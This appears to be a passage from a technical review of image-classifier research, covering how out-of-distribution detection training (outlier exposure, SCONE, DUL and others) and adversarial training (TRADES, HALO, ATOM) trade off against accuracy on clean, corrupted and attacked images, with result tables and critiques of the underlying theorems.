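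| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy | CIFAR-100, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with MSP | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% | 80.99% | 55.95% | 74.63% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% | 80.21% | 45.48% | 22.29% |
| Energy loss | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% | 80.53% | 48.14% | 13.47% |
| POEM | 94.32% | 78.89% | 3.32% | 78.15% | 42.18% | 9.89% |
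| Prior network | 95.69% | 85.52% | 4.28% | 78.90% | 50.14% | 18.36% |
| WOODS | 96.01% | 80.14% | 7.12% | 80.69% | 54.38% | 38.15% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% | 80.80% | 56.73% | 47.60% |
| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% | 81.30% | 56.27% | 12.49% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy drops in changed conditions. On CIFAR-10, the energy loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.01 points and POEM lowered it by 1.79, but both lowered accuracy under noise by a little over eight points. Better detection didn't always come with a larger drop either. The prior network accepted fewer unfamiliar images than outlier exposure, but its accuracy fell only 1.8 points under noise. That result depended on the training outliers, since the drop was 8.1 points with the 597 ImageNet classes that *OpenOOD v1.5* prescribes.

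The size of the trade-off also depends on the loss weight λ. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with λ = 0.0005, a thousandth of the usual value, cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 35.2% to 8.4% but raised the error rate under noise from 9.6% to 13.6%. Increasing λ to 0.5 lowered the accepted share only to 5.6% and raised the error rate to 18.5%, which was more than half of the total increase in errors. With the energy loss, a λ of 0.0001 lowered the accepted share from 20.6% to 14.7% and left the error rate under noise almost unchanged. Only the trends in this test are reliable, because its standard network made fewer errors under noise than the one in the table (9.6% against 12.7%).

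### Fog, frost and glass blur

Zhang and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 15 artificial corruptions. The table gives error rates for some of them, with outlier exposure on two sets of outliers:

| Corruption | Standard | Downsampled ImageNet | 597 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 53.35% | 67.20% | 65.68% |
| Impulse noise | 44.07% | 70.93% | 56.49% |
| Glass blur | 42.35% | 81.99% | 51.96% |
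| Frost | 18.02% | 31.78% | 24.64% |
| Snow | 14.39% | 22.41% | 18.57% |
| Fog | 9.61% | 11.43% | 10.56% |
| Contrast | 18.19% | 16.99% | 16.38% |
| JPEG compression | 18.61% | 21.37% | 41.25% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.64% | 32.42% | 30.00% |

Fog did little harm here, and outlier exposure even reduced errors on images with altered contrast. But on images with glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the error rate nearly doubled to 82% with the downsampled outliers. That is not much better than guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time. So a single figure for "accuracy under covariate shift" depends heavily on which corruptions it includes.

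Both outlier sets come from ImageNet, so their subject matter is similar, yet exposure to one made the network fail on glass blur and exposure to the other made it fail on JPEG compression. A plausible explanation is that outlier exposure taught the network to treat traces of image processing as signs of unfamiliar content. If so, developers could avoid some of the loss by resizing and compressing outliers in the same way as normal images.

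On 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure did almost no harm to accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 74.84% to 74.75%, and the average error over the 15 corruptions improved from 57.9% to 57.1%. But outlier exposure also hardly improved detection, and a method that barely changes how the network reacts to new objects can be expected to do little harm elsewhere. The network trained with it still accepted 53.6% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.2% for the standard network with the MSP and 51.9% with the energy score.

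### A second test with outlier exposure

Li and colleagues found a larger loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds. For outlier exposure, they used the 597-class outliers and λ = 0.5. They tested the models on the same 15 corruptions and on two other image collections: CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and STL-10, which shares nine of them. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 points across these tests, although it improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar images.

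The two other collections contain no added noise, so the loss isn't limited to artificially degraded images. But both collections and the outliers include many ImageNet images, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs in general, which would make the test unusually hard for it.

Some of this loss was visible in clean accuracy, which Li and colleagues report also fell significantly. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a trained network with the same outliers, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points on average over the 15 corruptions but by only 0.2 on clean images. Their result is smaller, but it is better evidence of a loss that clean accuracy does not show.

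Li and colleagues conclude that developers should choose deliberately between detecting a change in the inputs and staying accurate despite it. For a noisy photograph or a scan from a different hospital, a correct label is usually more useful than a warning. Using a network's uncertainty as a warning also conflicts with designs and data augmentation that keep outputs the same under such changes.

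### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the loss, which they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. Their theorem links the outlier exposure loss on new objects to the cross-entropy on known objects under changed conditions. They measure the difference between two sets of class probabilities by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.37 from uniform outputs.

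For an image of a new object, the outlier exposure loss L with K classes is at least ln K, and only uniform outputs reach this minimum. The outputs' distance from uniform is at most √((L − ln K)/2), so a loss close to the minimum means the outputs are close to uniform. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.303. A loss of 2.323 puts the outputs within 0.1 of uniform, so no class can have a probability above 0.2.

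The next step extends this to known objects in changed conditions. The discrepancy *d* is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the changed images minus the average distance on the new objects, for whichever pair of networks that training could produce makes this difference largest. If *d* is small, two networks that agree on new objects must also nearly agree on known objects in fog.

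One network in this set could give uniform outputs for every image. A network trained by outlier exposure agrees with it on new objects, so when *d* is small, the trained network's outputs for foggy cars must be nearly uniform too. A nearly uniform output gives the correct class a low probability, which makes the cross-entropy high. Put together, these steps give

cross-entropy on changed images ≥ C − √2 · average of √(L − ln K) − 2*d*

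The average is over new objects at test time, and C does not depend on the trained network. As the outlier exposure loss falls, the lower bound on the cross-entropy rises.

### How strong is the theorem?

The theorem's main statement leaves C unspecified, but we can calculate it from the proof. If every image has one certain label and a uniform network is available, C is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes. Even with a perfect outlier exposure loss and no discrepancy, the theorem therefore guarantees only a cross-entropy of 0.8. A network that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and divides the rest equally among the other nine has that cross-entropy, and it labels every image correctly. The theorem limits confidence, so it can't establish a loss of accuracy.

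A large discrepancy can also make the bound uninformative. Suppose one of the available networks does both jobs perfectly, giving uniform outputs for new objects and certain, correct outputs for known objects in fog. It agrees with the always-uniform network on new objects, but its outputs for known objects in fog are 0.9 away from uniform. The discrepancy *d* is then at least 0.9, and the bound is at most 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so the bound rules out nothing. The theorem is informative only if no available network can do both jobs well, which is the point in dispute.

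Zhang and colleagues argue, with example images, that *d* should be limited in practice because some new objects look very similar to known ones. But *d* compares averages over whole collections, so a few lookalikes make detection harder for those images without forcing the network to treat all crates and all foggy cars alike.

Measurements support the mechanism more strongly than the theorem does. Fine-tuning with the energy loss made the network much less certain about known objects, raising the average entropy of its outputs on changed CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05, where the maximum is 2.30. But greater uncertainty can't be the only cause of the lost accuracy, because with the 597-class outliers the entropy rose only to 0.14 and accuracy under noise still fell from 87.35% to 83.67%.

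### SCONE and unlabelled images from deployment

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) proposed SCONE, which trains on images that a system collects during use. These are an unlabelled mixture of normal images, known objects in changed conditions and new objects.

SCONE builds on WOODS, which treats an energy above 0 as a sign of an unfamiliar input. WOODS trains the model to give as many unlabelled images as possible an energy above 0, provided that only a small share of the labelled normal images exceed 0 and the classification loss on the labelled images stays low. If the unlabelled images include foggy cars, training pushes their energy above 0 along with that of the crates, and the model's outputs for the cars become more uncertain.

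SCONE requires the labelled normal images to have an energy below a negative margin, instead of just below 0. Foggy cars have features close to those of clear cars, so lowering the energy of clear cars should also lower the energy of foggy ones. Bai and colleagues support this with a proof for two classes whose logits always sum to zero. In that case, an image with an energy of −1 has a gap of 1.65 between its logits, and an image with an energy of −3 has a gap of 6.0. If fog can change the gap by at most 4, it may change the first image's predicted label but not the second's.

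The logits of an ordinary network don't have to add up to zero, so its energy can fall without any gap between logits widening. A margin on the energy therefore doesn't guarantee stable labels in such a network, and the case for SCONE depends on experiments.

In one experiment, handwritten digits were the normal data, and the unlabelled mixture was 30% clean digits, 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing:

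| Training | Clean digits | Corrupted digits | Clothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 97.88% | 88.10% | 0.194% |
| SCONE | 97.79% | 96.51% | 0.017% |

On CIFAR-10 images under changed conditions, Bai and colleagues report an even larger gain, from 52.76% accuracy with WOODS to 84.69% with SCONE. But WOODS was designed for mixtures without known objects in changed conditions, so much of the gain may come from repairing damage that WOODS caused. The unlabelled images also contain the same kinds of change as the test images, so these results show adaptation to conditions the system has already been exposed to.

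Zhang and colleagues ran SCONE without giving it any images of known objects in changed conditions. Its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 78.80%, lower than with either WOODS or standard training. On CIFAR-100 it kept its accuracy under noise but accepted 47.6% of unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points across runs. This isn't a fair test of SCONE as Bai and colleagues designed it, but it is informative for developers who must release a system before collecting images of the conditions it will meet.

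### Decoupled uncertainty learning

Zhang and colleagues designed DUL to signal when an input is unfamiliar without changing the class probabilities that determine the label. The network outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The average probability of a class is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers.

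Outputs of 70, 20 and 10 give the same label and the same average probabilities (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) as outputs of 3.5, 1 and 0.5. But the standard deviation of the top class's probability is 0.05 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Zhang and colleagues call this spread distributional uncertainty and use it as the OOD score.

DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier and adds two loss terms for outliers. One applies a penalty until an outlier's distributional uncertainty exceeds its original value by a set margin. The other penalises any change in the outlier's average class probabilities. The network can therefore mark an outlier as unfamiliar without moving towards uniform outputs. This avoids the theorem's conflict because DUL does not minimise the outlier exposure loss.

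Tests that add the second term to other methods suggest that it protects accuracy under noise. Adding it to the energy loss on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under noise from 79.03% to 87.45%, but it also raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 3.6% to 6.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.10% to 95.19%. With outlier exposure, accuracy under noise recovered to 87.41%, but the accepted share rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Such a trade-off is expected when one term trains the model to give uniform outputs and the other trains it to keep its outputs unchanged.

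Zhang and colleagues say that DUL achieves state-of-the-art detection without sacrificing accuracy in changed conditions. Their results support the accuracy claim. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, DUL was 0.66 points more accurate than standard training, about as much as results vary between runs, so there is no sign of a loss. Its detection was good but not the best, since the energy loss, POEM and the prior network all accepted fewer unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10. On the 200 ImageNet classes, DUL accepted 49.1% of unfamiliar images, only 2.5 points fewer than the best post-hoc score on the standard network.

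The average detection figures also hide large differences between test sets. In one CIFAR-100 run, DUL accepted none of a set of resized scene photographs but 44.65% of cropped ones from the same source, perhaps again because the outliers were downsampled images.

With DUL, noise still raises the distributional uncertainty of known objects, even though it changes their class probabilities less than before. On CIFAR-10, average uncertainty rose from −21.2 on clean images to −17.0 under moderate noise and −14.6 under the strongest noise (higher values mean more uncertainty). A system could therefore label a noisy car correctly and still reject it as unfamiliar. The detection figures compare unfamiliar images with clean, familiar ones, so they don't measure how often this happens.

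### Counting correct labels and useful warnings together

Wang and colleagues propose a joint measure for this situation, outlier-aware accuracy, which is the share of all test images that count as correct. An accepted image counts as correct if the model labels it correctly. A flagged image counts as correct only if it comes from changed conditions and the model would have mislabeled it.

Suppose a test has 50 clear images, of which a network labels 48 correctly, and 50 foggy ones, of which it labels 35 correctly. The result depends on what the detector flags:

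| Images flagged | Accepted with a correct label | Foggy, flagged, with a wrong label | Outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| All foggy images | 48 | 15 | 0.63 |
| Only mislabelled foggy images | 83 | 15 | 0.98 |

The detector that flags every foggy image would score best on an AUROC for separating clear from foggy images, but it has the lowest outlier-aware accuracy because it discards 35 correct labels.

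Wang and colleagues average the measure over all thresholds. With the MSP as the score, the average was 0.661 for standard training and 0.623 for outlier exposure, which used millions of web photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure also made the network worse at detecting corrupted ImageNet images. With the largest logit as the score, its AUROC was 64.12%, against 67.92% for standard training. On this larger benchmark, outlier exposure reduced both robustness and sensitivity rather than trading one for the other.

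The measure has its own weakness, because it counts a flagged error as much as a correct label. A network also scores 0.98 if it mislabels and flags all 50 foggy images, accepts all the clear images and labels 48 of them correctly. A system using this network would get no correct labels in fog, while the best detector in the table would give it 35. Comparisons should therefore also report the share of changed images that the system both accepts and labels correctly.

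## How is this related to the price of adversarial robustness?

The usual defence against adversarial attacks is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked copies of its normal images. This tends to reduce clean accuracy, as does outlier exposure, which trains the network on outliers. But adversarial training trains the network to ignore small changes in the input, whereas outlier exposure trains it to react to unfamiliar content.

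Ordinary training minimises the average loss on normal images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image x with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

average over normal images of max over |a| ≤ ε of loss(x + a, y)

Here *a* is the alteration, *y* the correct label and *ε* the limit on the alteration's size. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Training first searches for a harmful alteration of each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Researchers estimate it with strong attacks, which can miss some harmful alterations, so the true value may be lower than reported.

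Robustness to adversarial changes doesn't have to conflict with sensitivity to unfamiliar objects. An unfamiliar object that changes pixel values by half their range makes a change about 16 times as large as an attacker's limit of 8/255, so a network could ignore every change the attacker is allowed to make and still react to the object. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem and got perfect classification and perfect detection under attack. In images, a conflict can arise if the patterns an attacker can manipulate also help tell classes apart.

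### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a simple model of this conflict in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One feature equals the class with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are only weakly related to the class, and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

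Suppose p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature, which is right 95% of the time.

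An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the centre of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1. The classifier that uses their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the reliable feature, because that feature is always 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier. If clean accuracy is 1 − δ and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, robust accuracy is at most

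δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The proof rests on inputs whose reliable feature contradicts the weak ones. Such an input may be an attacked example of class +1 or an unaltered example of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The two look identical, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. The contradiction occurs in 95% of attacked inputs but only 5% of normal ones, so giving up one point of clean accuracy can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because it holds even for a classifier that knows the true probabilities.

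*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these attacked inputs aren't proper adversarial examples, because in this model the attack changes which answer is most likely to be correct. In the example above, the reliable feature of a typical attacked input of class +1 favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the 900 weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew the true probabilities would also answer −1.

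*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, limits attacks on photographs to changes small enough that the true label should stay the same. The theoretical model still applies to photographs if they contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence of this in handwritten digits. A standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the class, while a robust one ignored them. Training on more of these pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

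### How TRADES balances the two aims

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which proposed the training method TRADES, splits errors under attack into two groups. The model mislabels some images even without an attack. It labels others correctly, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an attack can change the label. If 15 of 100 images belong to the first group and 37 to the second, clean accuracy is 85% and robust accuracy is 48%.

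The loss has a separate term for each group. With f(x) for the network's class probabilities, it is the average over normal images of

−log f_y(x) + β · max over |a| ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + a))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the probabilities and is 0 if they stay the same. A larger β gives more weight to stability.

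Suppose two networks classify the same image, and the first of three classes is correct:

| Outputs without attack | Outputs under attack | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the first network has the lower loss, even though the attack changes the label it assigns. At β = 6, the second has the lower loss because its outputs are stable, although it is less confident. Both networks label the unaltered image correctly, so stability lowers only confidence here. Clean accuracy falls if the network becomes stable by discarding features it needs to separate the classes.

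*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compared plain adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. Plain adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of 82.92% and a robust accuracy of 46.74%. TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%, so its clean accuracy was 3.25 points lower and its robust accuracy 0.88 points higher.

### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

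*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. If images from different classes always differ by more than 2ε, no image can be within ε of both classes, so a classifier can correctly label every image within ε of either one. For example, if class A lies at −1, class B at 1 and ε is 0.5, a boundary at 0 is perfectly accurate and robust. The paper finds that standard image benchmarks are separated in this way, unlike the overlapping classes of Tsipras and colleagues. It concedes that some images in the full distribution may be closer together, but these would have to be too rare to appear in the test sets.

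This shows that a good classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training can find one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image could be robust around every training image and still mislabel many new ones. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that real networks might rely on fragile patterns even if a perfect classifier exists. The separation argument therefore points to the training method, the network or the amount of data as the cause of the trade-off, rather than the task itself.

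Studies have found that more training data can both expose the trade-off and reduce it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, because the altered copies worked as extra data. With more images, the standard network overtook the robust one. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that, even in linear regression where a perfect, robust solution exists, training on altered copies can increase clean error when data are limited. Adding unlabelled data can remove this increase. On CIFAR-10, their approach improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training without the unlabelled images. The two findings are compatible because extra data can help a robust network and still help a standard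 one more.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off to how robustness is defined. Standard definitions require the output to stay constant when an image is altered within a set limit, even if the true class probabilities change. Suppose the true probability of car is 0.9 for an image and 0.8 for an altered copy. A network that gives both the same probability must be wrong by at least 0.05 on one of them. Pang and colleagues propose that the output should follow the true probabilities, which removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. But nobody knows the true probabilities for a photograph, so training has to rely on estimates.

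### Images that still fail after adversarial training

Wang and Liu attribute the loss of clean accuracy to images on which the network has learned stability too well and which lie too close to the decision boundary. Many researchers have instead blamed hard images that the network hasn't learned well enough. To test that explanation, Wang and Liu measured how far random noise and attacks move a network's logits. After standard training, random noise moved the logits further for images that ended up with a wrong label than for images that kept a correct one. After adversarial training, attacks moved the logits less for the images that ended up with a wrong label.

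Part of this result has a simpler explanation. An image that starts close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so many of the failures will involve small changes. The failures also include images that the network mislabelled before the attack. Comparing images that started at the same distance from the boundary would better test whether the network has over-learned some of them.

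Their remedy, RPAT, adds a loss that makes the logits change in proportion to the alteration. Halfway between the original image and its attacked copy, the logits should have moved half the distance. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy in brackets, for a ResNet-18 averaged over three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% (46.74%) | 56.56% (25.02%) | 46.32% (17.07%) |
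| With RPAT | 83.20% (48.00%) | 58.22% (24.88%) | 47.68% (17.77%) |
| TRADES | 79.67% (47.62%) | 55.39% (24.51%) | 46.75% (16.60%) |
| With RPAT | 80.02% (47.47%) | 57.50% (25.05%) | 48.77% (16.92%) |

RPAT mostly improved either clean or robust accuracy without hurting the other, so some of the loss was avoidable. But the gains are at most about two percentage points. A standard ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remains.

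### How accurate are the most robust networks?

Larger networks and more data have narrowed the gap much further. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, which was trained with extra images, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%. A network trained with a million synthetic images instead reached 88.50% and 64.64%.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) retested several newer networks and then replaced their last layer with one based on distance from class centres. The tests limited adversarial perturbations to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet test used only 5,000 images.

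| Network tested | Clean, original | Robust, original | Clean, new layer | Robust, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.7% | 74.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, least robust | 85.3% | 58.0% | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 73.6% | 42.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% | 60.6% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network, from a 2024 study by Bartoldson and others, is only a few points less accurate on clean images than a good standard network. But it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when attacked. On CIFAR-100, more than half of the images remain vulnerable.

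Wang explains the new layer's effect by its sensitivity to changes in the features. In the ordinary last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features were at an average angle of 67° to the correct class's weight vector and 90° to the others. When the angle is near 90°, the dot product of the two vectors is close to zero, so a small change in the features can change it by a large proportion. Suppose the features and the class vector both have length 10, the angle between them is 85° and an attack adds a change of length 1 along the class vector. The dot product more than doubles, but the distance between the two vectors changes by less than 8%. Wang argues that this low sensitivity makes distances more robust but worse at picking up fine differences between classes.

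The argument has a gap, because labels depend on the differences between class scores, not on the proportional change in one score. Choosing the nearest class centre m_k is also the same as choosing the class with the highest m_k · z − |m_k|²/2, where z is the feature vector. This is a linear layer with weights m_k and bias −|m_k|²/2 for each class. Using distance therefore can't by itself make the labels more robust if the features and the class centres m_k stay the same.

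Wang's component tests support this. On ImageNet, a plain distance layer lowered clean accuracy to 76.5% and robust accuracy to 55.1%. The full method did better by combining fixed class centres with centres estimated from the current batch of images. An image's predicted label can therefore depend on the other images in its batch, which is a drawback where outputs need to be stable. Standard attacks are also less reliable against a distance layer, so Wang designed a special test for it, but other researchers may find stronger attacks.

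### Robust classifiers are often worse detectors

Croce and colleagues measured how well the adversarially trained networks in RobustBench detect unfamiliar images, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. CIFAR-10 was the normal data, and the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. Many networks trained against small per-pixel changes did worse than a standard network. Extra data improved detection in standard training but not in adversarial training. On ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues found that detection recovered as adversarial training became milder.

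Networks trained against a limit on the Euclidean length of the alteration detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as standard ones, possibly because this limit is tighter overall. RobustBench sets it at 0.5, while a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image has a length of 1.74. A network that only has to ignore smaller changes may keep more of the features that reveal unfamiliar content.

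On normal images, networks adversarially trained against per-pixel changes had an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network. Most of them were underconfident, which fits the TRADES example, where the more stable network was also less confident. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference in calibration error but didn't remove it.

On corrupted images, by contrast, robust networks, especially those trained with the Euclidean limit, tended to be more accurate than standard ones. Outlier exposure had the reverse effects in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which supports a link between the two trade-offs. But the link doesn't always hold. One RobustBench network was both robust and better than the standard network at detecting unfamiliar images, because its training method, RATIO, was designed for both.

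### Training the detector against attacks

An attacker can target the OOD score as well as the label, by altering an unfamiliar image so that the detector accepts it or a normal image so that the detector rejects it. Outlier exposure offers almost no protection against either attack. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure accepted 3.66% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 99.94% with one.

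ATOM adds an extra class for outliers and trains on attacked copies of them:

cross-entropy on normal images + λ · average over outliers of max over |a| ≤ ε of −log f_unknown(x + a)

ATOM attacks only half of the outliers in each batch, to preserve detection when there is no attack. It also selects outliers that the network finds difficult. For CIFAR-10, each training round draws 400,000 candidates, ranks them by their probability of being "unknown", skips the lowest eighth and keeps the next 100,000. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ATOM accepted 1.69% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 20.55% with one. The rate under attack was about 24 points higher when outliers were chosen at random, and about 79 points higher when training included no attacks. Chen and colleagues report that classification accuracy on normal data didn't suffer.

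ATOM leaves normal images unprotected because it never attacks them during training. RATIO and a related method, ALOE, attack both normal images and outliers, and train the network to give the attacked normal images the correct label and the attacked outliers uniform outputs. The two methods use the same loss, but RATIO limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image, while ALOE limits the change to each pixel.

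HALO extends TRADES to outliers, with one term that pushes the network's outputs on them toward uniform and another that keeps those outputs stable under attack. For normal images, it keeps both TRADES terms and adds a helper term. This term is meant to let the network react to changes larger than the attack's limit while it learns to resist those within it. It doubles the alteration that the attack found and trains the network to give the resulting image the label that a standard network gives the image with the undoubled alteration.

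Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with six sets of unfamiliar images. The table averages their AUROCs over the six sets, with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | No attack | Normal images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
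| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

Protecting normal images made detection worse when there was no attack. In that setting, ALOE's AUROC was about 20 points lower than ATOM's. HALO recovered most of that difference but was still 5.5 points worse than outlier exposure.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also compared accuracy and detection in networks with similar robust accuracy, averaging the results over three runs. HAT is TRADES with the helper term but without outliers.

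| Normal data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.57% | 47.98% | 71.94% | 46.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 83.64% | 47.62% | 76.34% | 43.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO without helper | 83.40% | 47.10% | 90.21% | 58.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO | 84.22% | 47.55% | 92.04% | 60.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.99% | 22.80% | 69.52% | 30.04% |
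| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 58.29% | 23.25% | 69.72% | 29.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO without helper | 60.44% | 22.88% | 77.22% | 26.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO | 60.54% | 22.78% | 77.24% | 30.05% |

HALO without the helper term is TRADES plus outliers, with the same β. Adding the outliers raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and changed robust accuracy by less than a point. So learning from outliers did not lower clean accuracy beyond the loss from adversarial training. The outliers may have helped because adversarial training needs more data than standard training. However, giving the outliers more weight in HALO improved detection but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

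The large loss in clean accuracy comes from adversarial training itself. HALO's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 11 points below the 95.45% that Wang, Vaze and Han reached with standard training of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 50% when both groups of images were attacked. HALO did only slightly better with the first 25 classes than with all 100, so the number of classes isn't the main reason for the low AUROC.

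HALO performed much better on German traffic signs, with an AUROC of 99.75% without an attack and 94.25% with both groups attacked. But the unfamiliar images were textures, which look nothing like traffic signs, so the result is little evidence of how well HALO would detect a damaged sign or an unknown one.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer forms of adversarial training are worth using in robots, with tasks in autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off a little, but the loss in ordinary performance still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

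Whether adversarial training reduces the total number of errors depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a standard network labels 95.45% of normal images correctly and none under attack, while HALO labels 84.22% correctly normally and 47.55% under attack. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker alters more than 19% of the images. For the most robust network that Wang tested, which scores 93.7% on normal images and 74.1% under attack, the break-even point is about 4%, assuming that a standard network of similar size is 97% accurate. Both break-even points count all errors equally. Adversarial training could still be worthwhile against rarer attacks if an attack would cause a crash and the extra errors on normal images were harmless.

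## What happens in road-scene perception?

A road scene can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. In anomaly segmentation, the network gives every pixel a class and an anomaly score, so it can label a car and flag a crate in the same image.

Most experiments start with a segmenter trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 19 classes, and measure its mIoU on the validation images before and after outlier training. Their detection metrics are average precision (AP) and FPR95, which here is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that finds 95% of anomalous ones. Two common test sets are Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has mostly small objects on roads that resemble those in Cityscapes, and Road Anomaly, which has 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other obstacles of many sizes.

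### Pasting objects into street scenes

The training outliers usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Chan and others (2021) use whole COCO photographs and train the segmenter to give the pixels in them high-entropy, or nearly uniform, outputs. Tian, Liu and colleagues argue in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) that this can harm performance on the normal classes, because the outlier images contain no road or cars to provide context.

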